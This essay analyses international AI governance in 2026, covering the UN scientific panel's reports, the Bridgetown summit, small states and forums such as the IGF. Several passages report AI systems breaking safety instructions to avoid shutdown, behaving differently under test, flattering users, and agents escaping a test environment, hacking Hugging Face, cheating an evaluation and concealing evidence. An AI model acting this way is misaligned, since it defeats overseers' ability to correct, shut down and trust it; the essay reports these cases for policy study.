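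The report shows signs of haste. The Panel says in the summary that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but in the economy chapter it gives the figure as roughly 60%, uses 1940 as the starting year, and limits the claim to the United States. It also repeats in the present tense the 2024 figure of 118 countries outside the major AI governance discussions, although 163 delegations were about to meet in Geneva. These slips don't affect the main findings, but a government that wanted to dismiss the report could cite them.

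### What the Panel found about frontier AI

The Panel found that AI is improving rapidly in many important domains, and at an accelerating pace in some, but still has weaknesses in reliability, factual accuracy, less widely used languages and long projects. A small number of organisations are responsible for this progress. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese ones 35, and the rest of the world 13. Private companies built 91% of notable models that year, so they make many of the decisions about safeguards and release.

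Outsiders struggle to check those decisions because companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mostly see the results that developers choose to share. Models also get almost perfect marks on a growing number of tests, so those tests can't show which of two very capable models is better. Some models may also recognise a test and behave differently during it, so a good result might not carry over to ordinary use.

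The most concrete evidence of risk concerns computer security. In a few weeks of testing around April 2026, preview versions of advanced models found many previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Attackers can use the same ability. The Panel relied for these examples on accounts from Mozilla and from Anthropic, which built one of the models. Both companies had firsthand knowledge of the facts, but Anthropic also had a product to promote.

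The Panel called AI agents, systems that plan and act towards a goal with little supervision, a "step change" for governance. Most existing oversight relies on a person seeing an output before anything happens, but an agent can do harm before anyone has looked. The Panel found no scientific guarantee that agents will follow their instructions, and no reliable method of keeping control of highly autonomous ones. Much of its evidence came from laboratory experiments, including some in which AI systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Such experiments show that a behaviour is possible, but are much weaker evidence of how often it would happen outside the laboratory.

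### The evidence dilemma

The Panel's best-known warning is that policymakers need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but by the time they have it, they may be too late to act on it. The Panel calls this the "evidence dilemma", a phrase it credits to the *International AI Safety Report*, an older assessment that Bengio also chairs.

The dilemma is sharpest for harms that are rare and irreversible. A government that waits for proof of harm from AI-generated fake videos will see real damage in the meantime, but it can still pass a law afterwards. If it waits for proof that AI helped somebody make a dangerous virus, a law may come too late. People who fear hasty regulation can accept this and still object that early rules may also be mistaken and that governments rarely repeal them. How much evidence is enough depends on which mistake would be worse, and the Panel's mandate leaves that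 judgement to governments.

The Panel called the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and described ways to shorten the wait. Researchers can build tests that change as models improve, look for hidden dangerous behaviour inside the models, and monitor systems after release through usage data and incident reports. All of these require access or information that companies control.

The Panel has the same problem, because it can only assess studies that already exist. When it cited test results on how well agents do AI research, it had to add that systems had improved since then and that the scores were a lower bound. It also interpreted the resolution's military exclusion as covering the military aspects of chemical and biological misuse.

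### The September and November briefs

The resolution lets the Panel publish thematic briefs between its annual reports. The Panel published the first, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September 2026. It covers an incident that OpenAI had disclosed two months earlier. During an internal test, the company's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

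Passages quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* distinguish two kinds of failure. An AI system may give a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge or misunderstands a request, which developers can often fix by making it more capable. It may also consistently act towards a goal that conflicts with what the user wanted, which specialists call misalignment. Making a misaligned system more capable can worsen the problem because the system gets better at pursuing the wrong goal. The Panel classified the Hugging Face incident as misalignment. The agents had worked together to cheat on an evaluation and hide the evidence, a goal nobody had given them, and had escaped their restricted test environment in the process.

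The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), gives two lessons. The immediate one is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity. The "more insidious" one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they have done. The incident supports the first more directly, because the agents did get out of their test environment. One incident could not establish the second, which is a general claim about training methods, so the Panel also drew on wider research. The difference matters for policy because any competent company can isolate a test network, but nobody has yet shown how to train such goals out reliably.

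The Panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat the uncertainty as proof of safety. Its members were less consistent in tone. In the press release, the Panel said that the traditional model of safeguarding was "unravelling". On the same day, Joëlle Barral, a Panel member and Google DeepMind executive, told reporters that investing in fear was "not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Bengio asked people to separate what scientists know from what they can plausibly extrapolate, about which experts still disagree.

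The Panel published its assessment two months after the disclosure, which is quick for the UN, but it did less checking to move that fast. It issued the brief as an "advance unedited version", and Oweke notes that briefs generally get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports.

A second brief, the UN Innovation Network's (UNIN) *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary dated 20 November 2026, explains that building frontier models is only one way for a country to gain AI capacity. It also covers testing in local languages. AI systems perform much worse in many underrepresented languages, and in some languages with little digital text, users can get around safety protections more easily. Countries can find these faults by working with native speakers to write sets of test questions.

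The preliminary report describes an error that an English test would miss. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A health ministry could catch such an error with a few nurses and a translator, at a tiny fraction of the cost of training a model, and would then have evidence that the developer may not have. The ministry could not make the developer fix the fault, but other governments whose people speak the same language could use its test.

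### Comparison with the climate panel and the Safety Report

The obvious model for the Panel is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate research for governments since 1988. The nearest equivalent in AI is the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of the 2023 Bletchley summit. The UK government published an interim version in 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025, shortly before the Paris AI summit.

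| | UN Panel | International AI Safety Report | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the authors | The Secretary-General proposes 40 people and the General Assembly appoints them | The UK government chose the chair, who recruited writers; about 30 countries and several international bodies named advisers | Scientists whom governments elect to lead the IPCC choose authors, mostly from government nominations |
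| Do governments approve the text? | No | No; their advisers comment on drafts | Yes; they approve the summary for policymakers line by line |
| From the latest evidence to publication | About a month for the newest source in the preliminary report | About eight weeks for the 2025 edition | About six months for the 2021 volume on physical science |
| Time between full reports | One year, with briefs in between | About a year, with shorter updates | Six to seven years |

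The last two rows show different delays. The evidence in a climate report is only months old when the report appears, although people often cite the IPCC's long cycle as proof that its method cannot work for AI. The wait for the next report is a greater difficulty. A government that consulted a six-year-old assessment of AI today would read nothing about ChatGPT.

### Independence and political acceptance

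Oweke describes the trade-off behind these designs. Governments will ignore a scientific body unless they see it as responsive to them, but it also needs freedom from them to be believed. In the IPCC, governments help choose the questions, comment on drafts and approve the summary, while scientists remain responsible for the evidence. The process is slow, and Oweke adds that approval has become harder as climate change has become more political. But because government officials approve the summary line by line, their ministers cannot easily disown it later.

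When governments negotiated the Panel, the bloc of developing countries wanted more say over nominations and a modest channel through which states could give administrative guidance. Richer countries strongly opposed the channel. They largely won on the Panel's text, which no government can edit, although states appointed the authors. Both sides also wanted to keep UN agencies at a distance, because the agencies compete for mandates and money, and neither wanted the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat alone. That office now coordinates the secretariat.

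Independence was probably the right choice for a field that moves this fast. If governments had to approve each sentence, a July report could not have covered April's discoveries, and the brief on Hugging Face would have needed the consent of the United States, where OpenAI is based. The lack of government approval may become a problem in 2027, when governments have to agree on "common understandings" about AI governance and none of them has accepted any of the Panel's findings. The United States has the least reason to feel bound by the findings because it voted against the Panel's members. However, the resolution provides for the co-chairs to update the General Assembly up to twice a year, and governments could use those sessions to record objections without rewriting the findings.

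Political acceptance also depends on the Panel keeping to its mandate, which allows it to inform policy but not prescribe it. At times it strays, as when its members write that companies "need" legal incentives to develop safer systems, which many governments would dispute. They also call a UN platform "one promising option" for regular talks between states, scientists and frontier developers. They may well be right, but a sceptical government will notice that a UN office coordinates the Panel's staff.

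### Does the definition of AI hide developers' responsibility?

Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, compares the Panel's definition of AI with earlier ones. In 2019 the OECD wrote of systems with "human-defined objectives" that are "designed to operate" with some autonomy, which attributed both the goals and the design to people. It dropped both phrases in 2023. The EU restored "designed to operate" in its AI Act a year later. The Panel removed it again, left out objectives altogether, and described machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", without mentioning the people who build them. Salvaggio fears that policymakers will copy this wording and also adopt the habit of looking at what a system does and not at who made it that way. He links this to Bengio's warnings about existential risk, which he thinks work as free advertising for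 the industry.

He is right about the sentence, and some of the Panel's other wording supports him. For instance, its members write that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", or exaggerated flattery, to prolong conversations. This wording leaves out companies' choice to reward the flattery.

But the rest of the report often assigns responsibility. Salvaggio himself begins with a passage in which the Panel names design and deployment decisions as the main causes of harm. The Panel also describes AI persuasion as "engineered, not inevitable", says that private firms decide on safeguards and release, and warns that teaching the public about AI is no substitute for developer responsibility. In September it traced the agents' misbehaviour to training methods, which companies choose.

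The legal danger is smaller than Salvaggio suggests. The EU AI Act places duties on "providers" and "deployers", which it defines separately from AI, so a law can hold a company responsible even if the law's definition of AI doesn't mention people. A warning can be free advertising for a company and still be correct, and only evidence about the systems can show whether it is. The Panel could answer most of the criticism in its next report by adding that people design these systems and set their objectives.

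### Does the Panel duplicate existing work?

The charge of duplication is harder to dismiss. When the UK government launched the 2025 Safety Report, Bengio described it as "a common basis for policymakers around the world". Eighteen months later, he and Ressa presented the Panel's report as a common baseline for governments everywhere, according to Mila, the Quebec AI institute he founded. The Panel cites the Safety Report repeatedly, on subjects from safety testing to open models, and lists it twice in the bibliography as separate works.

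A less obvious problem with the overlap is that a minister who reads the same warning about loss of control in both reports may think two groups of scientists reached it separately, when the groups have a chair in common and the second relied on the first. If the Safety Report contains an error, the Panel could easily repeat it.

The Panel replies that other assessments have a limited geographical mandate, cover only some sectors or lack continuity, and that the Panel is the only standing UN body with a mandate to assess AI regularly. The point about continuity is the weakest, since the Safety Report has appeared every year since 2024. The point about coverage is stronger because the Safety Report deals with the risks of general-purpose AI, while the Panel also assesses crop forecasting, medical screening, children's rights, jobs and languages, including many uses of narrower systems.

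The better reply is that the Panel answers to more countries. About 30 countries named advisers to the Safety Report, whereas every UN member could vote on the Panel's 40 scientists, who include people from Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde and Saint Kitts and Nevis. A government without its own AI laboratory may trust a finding about frontier AI more readily if it comes from the Panel, even if the underlying studies are the same.

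So some repetition is worthwhile, but the Panel's members have limited time and could spend less of it reviewing frontier risks from scratch. They could start from the Safety Report, state openly where they disagree with it, and use the time saved to work on subjects it does not cover, such as the local-language tests. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page promises the next annual report in time for the New York Dialogue in May 2027, which gives the members almost a year, compared with about three months for the first.

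## Small and non-aligned states as hosts and negotiators

The Panel's members met again in November 2026 in Barbados, an island of fewer than 300,000 people with no frontier AI developer. The UN and the Barbadian government held an AI safety summit alongside the meeting, according to *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026), from WAM, the United Arab Emirates' state news agency. Barbados offered a venue outside both of the main AI powers and had a prime minister, Mia Mottley, who was good at getting large countries to discuss small countries' problems.

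### What a small state can and cannot do

The simplest way a small state can help is by providing a place to meet, which does not require it to hold any particular view on AI. In May 2024, American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva, Switzerland, so neither side had to be the other's guest.

A small state can also raise a subject that larger ones have neglected. After a debt crisis in 2018, Barbados wrote a clause into its new bonds that let it delay payments after a natural disaster. Prime Minister Mia Mottley then promoted such clauses in the Bridgetown Initiative, her 2022 plan for reforming loans to vulnerable countries, and in 2023 the World Bank announced a similar pause for some borrowers. The idea spread partly because Barbados could try it on its own debt first. Barbados cannot test a limit on frontier AI in the same way, because it has no frontier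 developers.

Small states have more influence when they act together. In a session summarised in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, speakers argued that countries such as Singapore and Malaysia could pool resources and use their combined markets to influence AI safety. Their main example was the AI Safety Network of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. The region has well over 600 million people, so it is harder for developers to ignore than a single small country.

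Private mediation is harder to assess because good mediators rarely talk about it. The great powers do not always need a mediator. In September 2026, for example, the United States and China agreed directly on a channel for AI incidents. A mediator would be more useful if that channel broke down, or if a foreign developer refused to discuss a dispute with a small country's government.

None of this gives a host control over developers or chips. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%, according to an estimate by the Panel repeated in a Brookings briefing, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Even friendly governments have little say over how that power is used. The briefing includes an anonymised summary of a discussion in July, after the US government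 had held back the release of Fable 5, a model from the American company Anthropic. Speakers said that many members of Pax Silica, an American-led group on technology supply chains, wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American frontier models.

### When a host is neutral

Some facts make it easier for other governments to see a host as neutral:

- The host has no leading developer to protect. A government that hopes to sell its own models has a reason to steer a discussion of safety tests.
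- Rival powers accept the host. The best sign is that they send people with the authority to commit them to something.
- The money does not compromise the host. A small country is more likely than a large one to need a sponsor, and a sponsor with a stake in the result can influence the guest list long before the meeting.

Few hosts meet every criterion. Switzerland has a long tradition of neutrality and no leading developer, but Google and other American AI companies employ researchers in Zurich. The United Arab Emirates has plenty of money, which has also allowed it to develop its own models. At a Bridgetown roundtable, its minister of state, Noura Al Kaabi, promoted the Falcon family of models, which includes one for the Emirati dialect. That experience is useful in a discussion of neglected languages, but having its own models would put her government in an awkward position if it chaired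 a dispute over whose models are safe.

How neutral a host needs to be therefore depends on the task. Any host can run a training course, but deciding how to compare American and Chinese test results, or what to say publicly about an incident, requires one that both sides trust.

### The Bridgetown Special Summit

The Barbados summit took place on 23 November 2026. Gill, the UN's technology envoy, told Goldberg in the interview *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation* that the idea came from concern about incidents in which AI models had hacked into websites and acted against the goals people had given them. He also wanted to broaden a debate that usually centres on a few laboratories, because any carelessly deployed system can harm a country.

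Gill noted that 135 countries had mentioned AI in their General Assembly speeches in September, up from about 50 a year earlier and three in 2017. The count is a good measure of attention but a poor measure of policy, since it includes any leader who mentions AI, whether they want more data centres or fewer.

Three days before the summit, the UN expected about 150 participants, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). They were to include ministers from Norway and Finland, heads of AI safety institutes, industry leaders and members of the Panel. The German newspaper Berliner Zeitung gives the number as more than 250. People could also take part online, which may explain some of the difference.

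The rank of the delegates is more informative than how many attended. The United States planned to send a senior diplomat, and the UN expected "Chinese experts", though it is unclear whether they would speak for their government. At Bletchley three years earlier, the United States had sent its vice-president and China a vice-minister. Both countries were willing to attend in Bridgetown, so Barbados was at least minimally acceptable as a host, but neither seems to have sent anyone with the authority to make major commitments. French President Emmanuel Macron and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, spoke by video.

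The organisers planned two roundtables. One was about managing risk, including evaluating models, learning from incidents and preparing for emergencies. The other was about access, inclusion and languages. The organisers left out military AI, although Secretary-General Guterres used the occasion to repeat his call for a ban on autonomous weapons. They did not plan a negotiated outcome but expected "calls to action and pledges".

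In the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, the hosts urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Guterres and Mottley also called on UN members to begin discussing a shared framework for managing AI risks. Guterres wanted them to develop it within a year, but his term ends in December 2026, so someone else will have to hold governments to that deadline.

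Berliner Zeitung describes the Call as a political appeal by the hosts, with no firm financial commitments and no named donors for the capacity fund that Guterres has proposed. It also found no evidence of a commitment from Washington or Beijing. Because the hosts issued the Call themselves, a delegate's presence in Bridgetown does not mean that the delegate's government supports it. Xinhua also reports that participants proposed regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI systems, to give each country a basic level of computing power. Nobody announced who would buy the chips or which country in each region would house them.

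The emphasis on capacity helped avoid an argument about safety, but it also addressed a real need. Before the summit, Gill cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. A warning about a dangerous model is of little use to a government that has nobody who can act on it. Still, more teams in poor countries would not make the models safer, and a developer could support all of the Call's requests to funders without changing how it tests or releases a system.

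### Mottley's kill switch

The most specific ideas from Bridgetown came up in an onstage conversation. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that Mottley, when asked, agreed that an AI laboratory should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the laboratory's models in an emergency. She added that the switch "has to be a condition of the sale".

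This is a clever way to apply pressure, because a buyer can set conditions without a treaty. But a developer could stop selling to Barbados, which has fewer people than many cities. A switch that cut off Barbadian users would also do nothing about an agent running on a server in another country, which is where an attack on a Barbadian bank would most likely come from. Her demand for payment is more useful in that case, but a Barbadian court would need some way to collect from a foreign company.

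A coalition could fix the first weakness. If all the Caribbean states put the same clause in their public contracts, a developer would lose more by refusing it, and larger buyers could copy the wording. In his video message, Macron similarly argued that companies should have to accept the principles of his call on AI security before they can enter a market. Europe's market is large enough to make that threat credible.

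### The Norway–Finland and Paris calls

Two groups of governments had issued their own calls before Bridgetown. Finnish president Alexander Stubb and Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre issued one of them, the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", during the General Assembly's high-level week in September 2026. By 20 November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed it. Finland's minister at the summit, Lulu Ranne, said the meeting had heeded the call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed*. Mottley said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, presumably the same one.

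The Paris Call for AI Security came out of a summit that Macron hosted. On 20 November UN News counted 17 states and 10 AI developers among its supporters, and three days later Macron spoke of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. The call has fewer governments behind it, but it has the signatures of developers, who are the ones who would have to change what they do. Voluntary signatures can only do so much to bind companies, so Macron wants to tie them to market access.

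The United States and China appear not to have signed either call, though UN News gave only totals. Berliner Zeitung cites an article in which Renata Dwan and Gill recall that neither country had backed earlier central initiatives on AI safety. They cannot have meant the Bletchley Declaration, which both countries signed, so they most likely meant the two calls of 2026. UN officials also promoted the calls before the summit without mentioning that either country had joined, which would be odd if one had.

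The sponsors are NATO members rather than non-aligned states. Norway was a founding member, Finland joined in 2023, and France, also a member, has a leading European developer, Mistral AI, to protect. Norway and Finland are small, but a Chinese official could reasonably see their call as coming from America's allies. Barbados, by contrast, belongs to the Non-Aligned Movement. But a Norwegian prime minister can probably get a private hearing in Washington more easily than a Barbadian one. The two kinds of small state could divide the work, with allies talking to the American government and non-aligned states hosting the meetings that China also has to attend.

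### Continuity between summits

The national summits that began at Bletchley have the opposite problem from the UN. They attract powerful people, but each host starts again.

| Summit | Emphasis | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, Britain, November 2023 | Frontier risks | A declaration by 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU |
| Seoul, South Korea, May 2024 | Frontier safety, with innovation and inclusion | Safety commitments from 16 developers, and a plan for a network of safety institutes |
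| Paris, France, February 2025 | Investment and public benefit | A declaration that the United States and Britain declined to sign |
| New Delhi, India, February 2026 | Development and shared benefits | A declaration by 86 countries, including the United States and China |
| Switzerland, June 2027 | Still to come | Still to come |

More countries signed AI summit declarations as the promises became vaguer. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), governments said that developers of unusually powerful systems had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and named testing and evaluation as ways to meet it. Three times as many countries signed the New Delhi text, which called for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI and listed voluntary initiatives. An AFP report in the Daily Tribune, *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust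 AI'*, notes that critics found the text too generic to protect the public. India did, however, get both the United States and China to sign, which France had not managed a year earlier.

Vague wording does not guarantee signatures, though. Turkey launched a voluntary pledge on AI's environmental impact at the climate talks in Antalya in November 2026. Only 11 governments had joined by the end of the talks, according to Discover Magazine's *A Global Pledge to Combat the Environmental Impact of AI* (2026). The United States and China were not among them. A host also needs time to recruit supporters and a reason for them to care about the subject.

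The Seoul commitments show that a new summit host may not follow up on pledges made under the previous one. SecurityWeek reported that companies including Google, Meta and OpenAI pledged to shut down their most advanced systems if they could not control the most extreme risks. They also had to publish their safety frameworks before the Paris summit. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) describes what followed by referring to a tracker that civil society released after the deadline. The French hosts had chosen a different emphasis for their summit and had no duty to check whether companies had kept the Seoul commitments.

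ITU's report recommends giving the summit series a more permanent structure, and the series' history supports this. The parts of the summits that lasted, the *International AI Safety Report* and the network of safety institutes, have people working on them between meetings, which the declarations did not.

Gill hopes to carry the ideas from Bridgetown through three meetings in 2027: the second Dialogue in New York in May, the Swiss summit in June and the G20 summit in Manchester in December. The order makes sense, but each meeting has different participants, and no host has to take up ideas from the previous meeting. With little effort, Switzerland and Britain could reduce the risk that these ideas are dropped by copying the G20's "troika", in which the previous, current and next hosts prepare together. Barbados would need a formal place in such a group, because it will host none of the three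 meetings.

### The Group of 77 and the Non-Aligned Movement

Most developing countries negotiate at the UN through the Group of 77, a bloc founded in 1964 that now has 134 members. Their diplomats first agree on a position, then choose one person to negotiate for everyone. China is not formally a member but usually joins them, hence the name "Group of 77 and China". This arrangement helps a country whose UN mission has five people and cannot send one to every meeting on AI.

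Guterres said in Bridgetown that 111 of the countries at the July Dialogue had never taken part in any discussion on AI. This cannot be literally true, because many of them had helped settle the Group's positions on the Dialogue. He probably meant most of the 118 countries that the UN's advisers had found outside the main initiatives. The Group is where many of those governments first had to decide what they wanted from AI governance.

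The 134 governments tend to agree on things that other countries would pay for, such as training, computing power and technology transfer. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-drafted resolution on AI capacity building without a vote, with American support and over 140 co-sponsors.

Members disagree about limits on developers because some of them have developers or hope to. India and the United Arab Emirates are building their own models and would have to follow any strict rule on testing or liability. Barbados buys its models abroad, so making laboratories pay for damage would cost it little unless they raised their prices or left its market. Members also disagree about how large a role to give civil society, since some of them restrict it at home.

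Small and non-aligned states are also divided over the great powers. Paraguay sided with the United States in the vote on the Panel, and in June 2026 Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama joined Pax Silica, according to Tanner and colleagues. Less than two weeks later, El Salvador's ambassador was co-chairing the Dialogue in Geneva and Costa Rica's minister was helping to lead its safety discussion. There is no sign that either official favoured the United States, and a country may join a supply-chain group just to attract investment. But a Chinese diplomat could cite their countries' membership of an American technology group as a reason to distrust the summary.

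The Non-Aligned Movement has about 120 members, most of them also in the Group of 77, and concentrates on security and politics. Its main role in AI has therefore been in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, where it has supported a binding treaty. Berliner Zeitung notes that governments recently extended these talks only until 2028. The Movement's members do not always vote together even on this issue, and India, a founder of the Movement, voted against a General Assembly resolution on such weapons in 2023. The Movement has much less to do on civilian AI. Governments kept military uses out of the Dialogue, and the Group of 77 already negotiates on most of what remains.

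### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China's proposed organisation is a useful test of neutrality because it makes a serious offer to developing countries and its host has much to gain. In July 2026, during the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish it. At the same event, China's planning agency released an action plan for cooperation in eight areas, including computing, open ecosystems and security.

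A government that the G7 never consulted can easily see the case for joining. Chinese officials present the organisation as a partner that will help countries build their own AI capability and narrow the "intelligence gap", in contrast to an exclusive club. They can also point to the many capable models that Chinese developers have released for anyone to download. A university in a poor country can use one today without waiting for a UN fund or an American export licence.

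The participants in the Brookings discussion noted that the organisation had few high-level signatories, no Western ones and few from Africa, and some thought it more of an "optics exercise" than a set of clear commitments. They also thought that China had done more for capacity through its open models than through diplomacy, which makes it unclear what the organisation would add. Brookings receives donations from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, all competitors of Chinese developers, so its discussions are not neutral either. But the small number of African signatories is a matter of fact. Africa also has the most countries outside the earlier initiatives, so an offer of inclusion should have been most attractive there.

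The organisation falls well short of the conditions for neutrality. China, its host, has leading developers to protect, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. The United States and its allies have stayed away. If Beijing also pays for the headquarters and most of the staff, as founding hosts often do, other members will find it hard to put subjects it dislikes on the agenda.

Chinese officials could point out that the UN is based in New York, in a country with even more powerful AI companies. But the US government does not choose the UN's members or write its agenda, and it regularly loses votes there, including the one on the Panel. China could make its own organisation more credible in the same way, by letting members elect a head from another country and publishing who pays for what.

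This matters little for training and equipment. A health ministry can take a Chinese course and an American grant in the same year, and may get better terms because the two countries are competing. But it matters a great deal if a Chinese model causes an accident in a member state and its government wants an independent account of what went wrong. Pax Silica would have the same difficulty with an American model. Participants in the Brookings discussion worried that the two groups together would make AI governance look like a choice between two camps. A small state that has joined one group will find it harder to host a meeting for both.

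## Forums where companies and civil society sit with governments

A host that both the United States and China trust can bring governments together, but governments do not build frontier AI. Developers know how their models behaved in testing, and they decide when to release, restrict or withdraw them. If two ministers agree that every new model should pass a certain test, they still need others to tell them whether the test works and to run it.

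People affected by AI systems also know things that ministers don't. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, partly by using a risk-scoring system that counted foreign nationality against applicants. Parents, lawyers and journalists took years to expose this. In a forum open only to governments, the Dutch delegation would have been the main source on how well the system was working.

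Companies and civil society groups also have their own interests. A developer may call a test impractical because it is expensive, and a campaign group may claim to speak for people who have never heard of it. Deciding how much power to give them is therefore harder than deciding whether to invite them.

### Being heard, drafting and voting

Most forums that call themselves multistakeholder let outsiders speak or send comments, but others decide what to do with that input. During the UN's 20-year review of digital policy, which ended in December 2025, the diplomats in charge set up an Informal Multistakeholder Sounding Board to widen the discussion, but only governments adopted the final text. A coalition of technical organisations praised the diplomats for setting up the board, according to CADE's *Technical Community Coalition for Multistakeholderism welcomes WSIS+20 outcome on internet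 governance*.

Companies and civil society groups have more influence when they help draft a text, because negotiators usually start from the existing draft. Governments can still change or reject it.

Very few international bodies let anyone other than governments vote. The main exception is the International Labour Organization, where each country sends two delegates from its government, one from its employers and one from its workers, and each delegate votes separately. They adopt conventions that bind the countries that ratify them. This works partly because unions and employers' associations have members and can show whom they represent, whereas nobody has a comparable claim to speak for everyone affected by AI.

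Having a say over a text also matters less if the text isn't binding. In September 2026, companies, academics and civil society joined governments in adopting five "Opinions" at an ITU policy forum in the Bahamas, on subjects such as digital divides and satellite connectivity, according to IT-Online's *Global dialogue shapes unified digital policy priorities* (2026). The Opinions are not binding, but were meant to help build consensus before the ITU's top decision-making conference two months later.

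### The Internet Governance Forum

The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) is the UN's longest experiment with open participation in digital policy. At a 2005 summit in Tunis, governments failed to agree on whether the United States should keep its special role in overseeing the internet's address system, and they created the IGF as a place to continue the debate.

The mandate of the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), set out in ITU's *World Summit on the Information Society*, has twelve parts. They include helping bodies with different responsibilities talk to one another, sharing good practice, and bringing new problems to the attention of whoever can deal with them. The IGF may make recommendations "where appropriate", but governments specified that it would be "neutral, non-duplicative and non-binding", would have no oversight role, and would take no part in the internet's daily operation.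 Its annual meetings do not produce negotiated outcomes.

The Secretary-General appoints an advisory group of about 50 people to plan those meetings. Around 40% of members come from governments, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *About the MAG*, and the rest are split roughly equally between the other groups, such as companies, civil society and the engineers who keep the internet running. Members serve as individuals, have an equal say, and aim for rough consensus, so one objector cannot normally block a decision. They choose the themes and workshops, which is real power in a body that decides nothing else, because a subject without a session gets little attention.

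In June 2026, Kenya, the host of the next Internet Governance Forum (IGF) meeting, proposed the theme "Governing the Future of Intelligence". According to the IGF's *IGF 2026 First Open Consultations and MAG Meeting* (2026), participants wanted more emphasis on internet governance, and the advisory group came to prefer "Governing the Internet in the Age of Intelligence". The change kept the meeting within its mandate, but it shows why the IGF could not easily become the main forum for AI. The IGF can discuss how AI agents behave online, but whether a company should release a model after a worrying test in its laboratory is much further from its subject.

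The 2026 meeting runs in Nairobi from 14 to 18 December, with more than 9,000 participants and 250 sessions expected, according to CADE's *Internet Governance Forum 2026 (IGF 2026)*. With that many sessions, most can do little more than raise a problem, so much of the useful work happens between meetings. In 2026 the advisory group set up four policy networks, one of them on AI. Informal groups called "dynamic coalitions" also study one topic each over several years, and the Internet Governance Forum's *Words to action* (2026) reports more than 180 national, regional and youth forums.

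### What the 20-year review changed

Until December 2025, the IGF had only temporary mandates, which governments renewed for five years in 2010 and for ten in 2015. They then made it a permanent UN forum in the General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), with a continuing secretariat in the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs. They also invited the Secretary-General to propose how to fund it sustainably.

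Governments did not change the powers of the Internet Governance Forum (IGF). They told it to report its outcomes to other UN bodies and called on those bodies to take the outcomes into account. This makes IGF participants' views more likely to be read, but participants have no right to a reply, because a UN agency can take a report into account without answering it.

The hardest argument was over a proposal to reserve a segment for governments. Members of the Group of 77 complained that governments and companies in richer countries increasingly shaped decisions that affected them (Global Partners Digital, 2025). The EU and others wanted to protect the IGF's openness. The compromise was a dialogue among governments "with the participation of all stakeholders". Six months later, the advisory group strongly supported the dialogue but had not yet defined its purpose.

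For some states this was probably a fight between open and closed government, but the developing countries had a point. Opening a forum to everyone can make it less equal than a meeting of states. Malawi and the United States each have one vote in the General Assembly. In a forum open to anyone who can get there, American companies, universities and charities can send hundreds of people, while Malawian ones may send two.

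### How an IGF text reached the Council of Europe

One IGF group did influence a decision outside the forum. It worked on network neutrality, the principle that internet providers should not favour some traffic over other traffic.

In May 2013 the Council of Europe, the human-rights organisation that later drafted the convention on AI, held a conference on network neutrality that led to a dynamic coalition within the IGF. The coalition's founder, Luca Belli, and another lawyer, Matthijs van Bergen, merged their separate proposals into a model law. They sent it to the coalition's mailing list in July for 30 days of comments, revised it, and took comments for another week in September. In December, *Protecting Human Rights through Network Neutrality* (Belli and van Bergen, 2013) presented the model to a Council of Europe committee, with a draft recommendation for ministers attached.

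The ministers adopted guidelines on 13 January 2016. Their central rule, as quoted in Agence Europe's *Council of Europe's commitment to net neutrality* (2016), is that internet traffic must be "treated equally, without discrimination, restriction or interference". The same seven words appear in the 2013 model, which is much stronger evidence of a forum's influence than the usual claim that it "informed" a policy.

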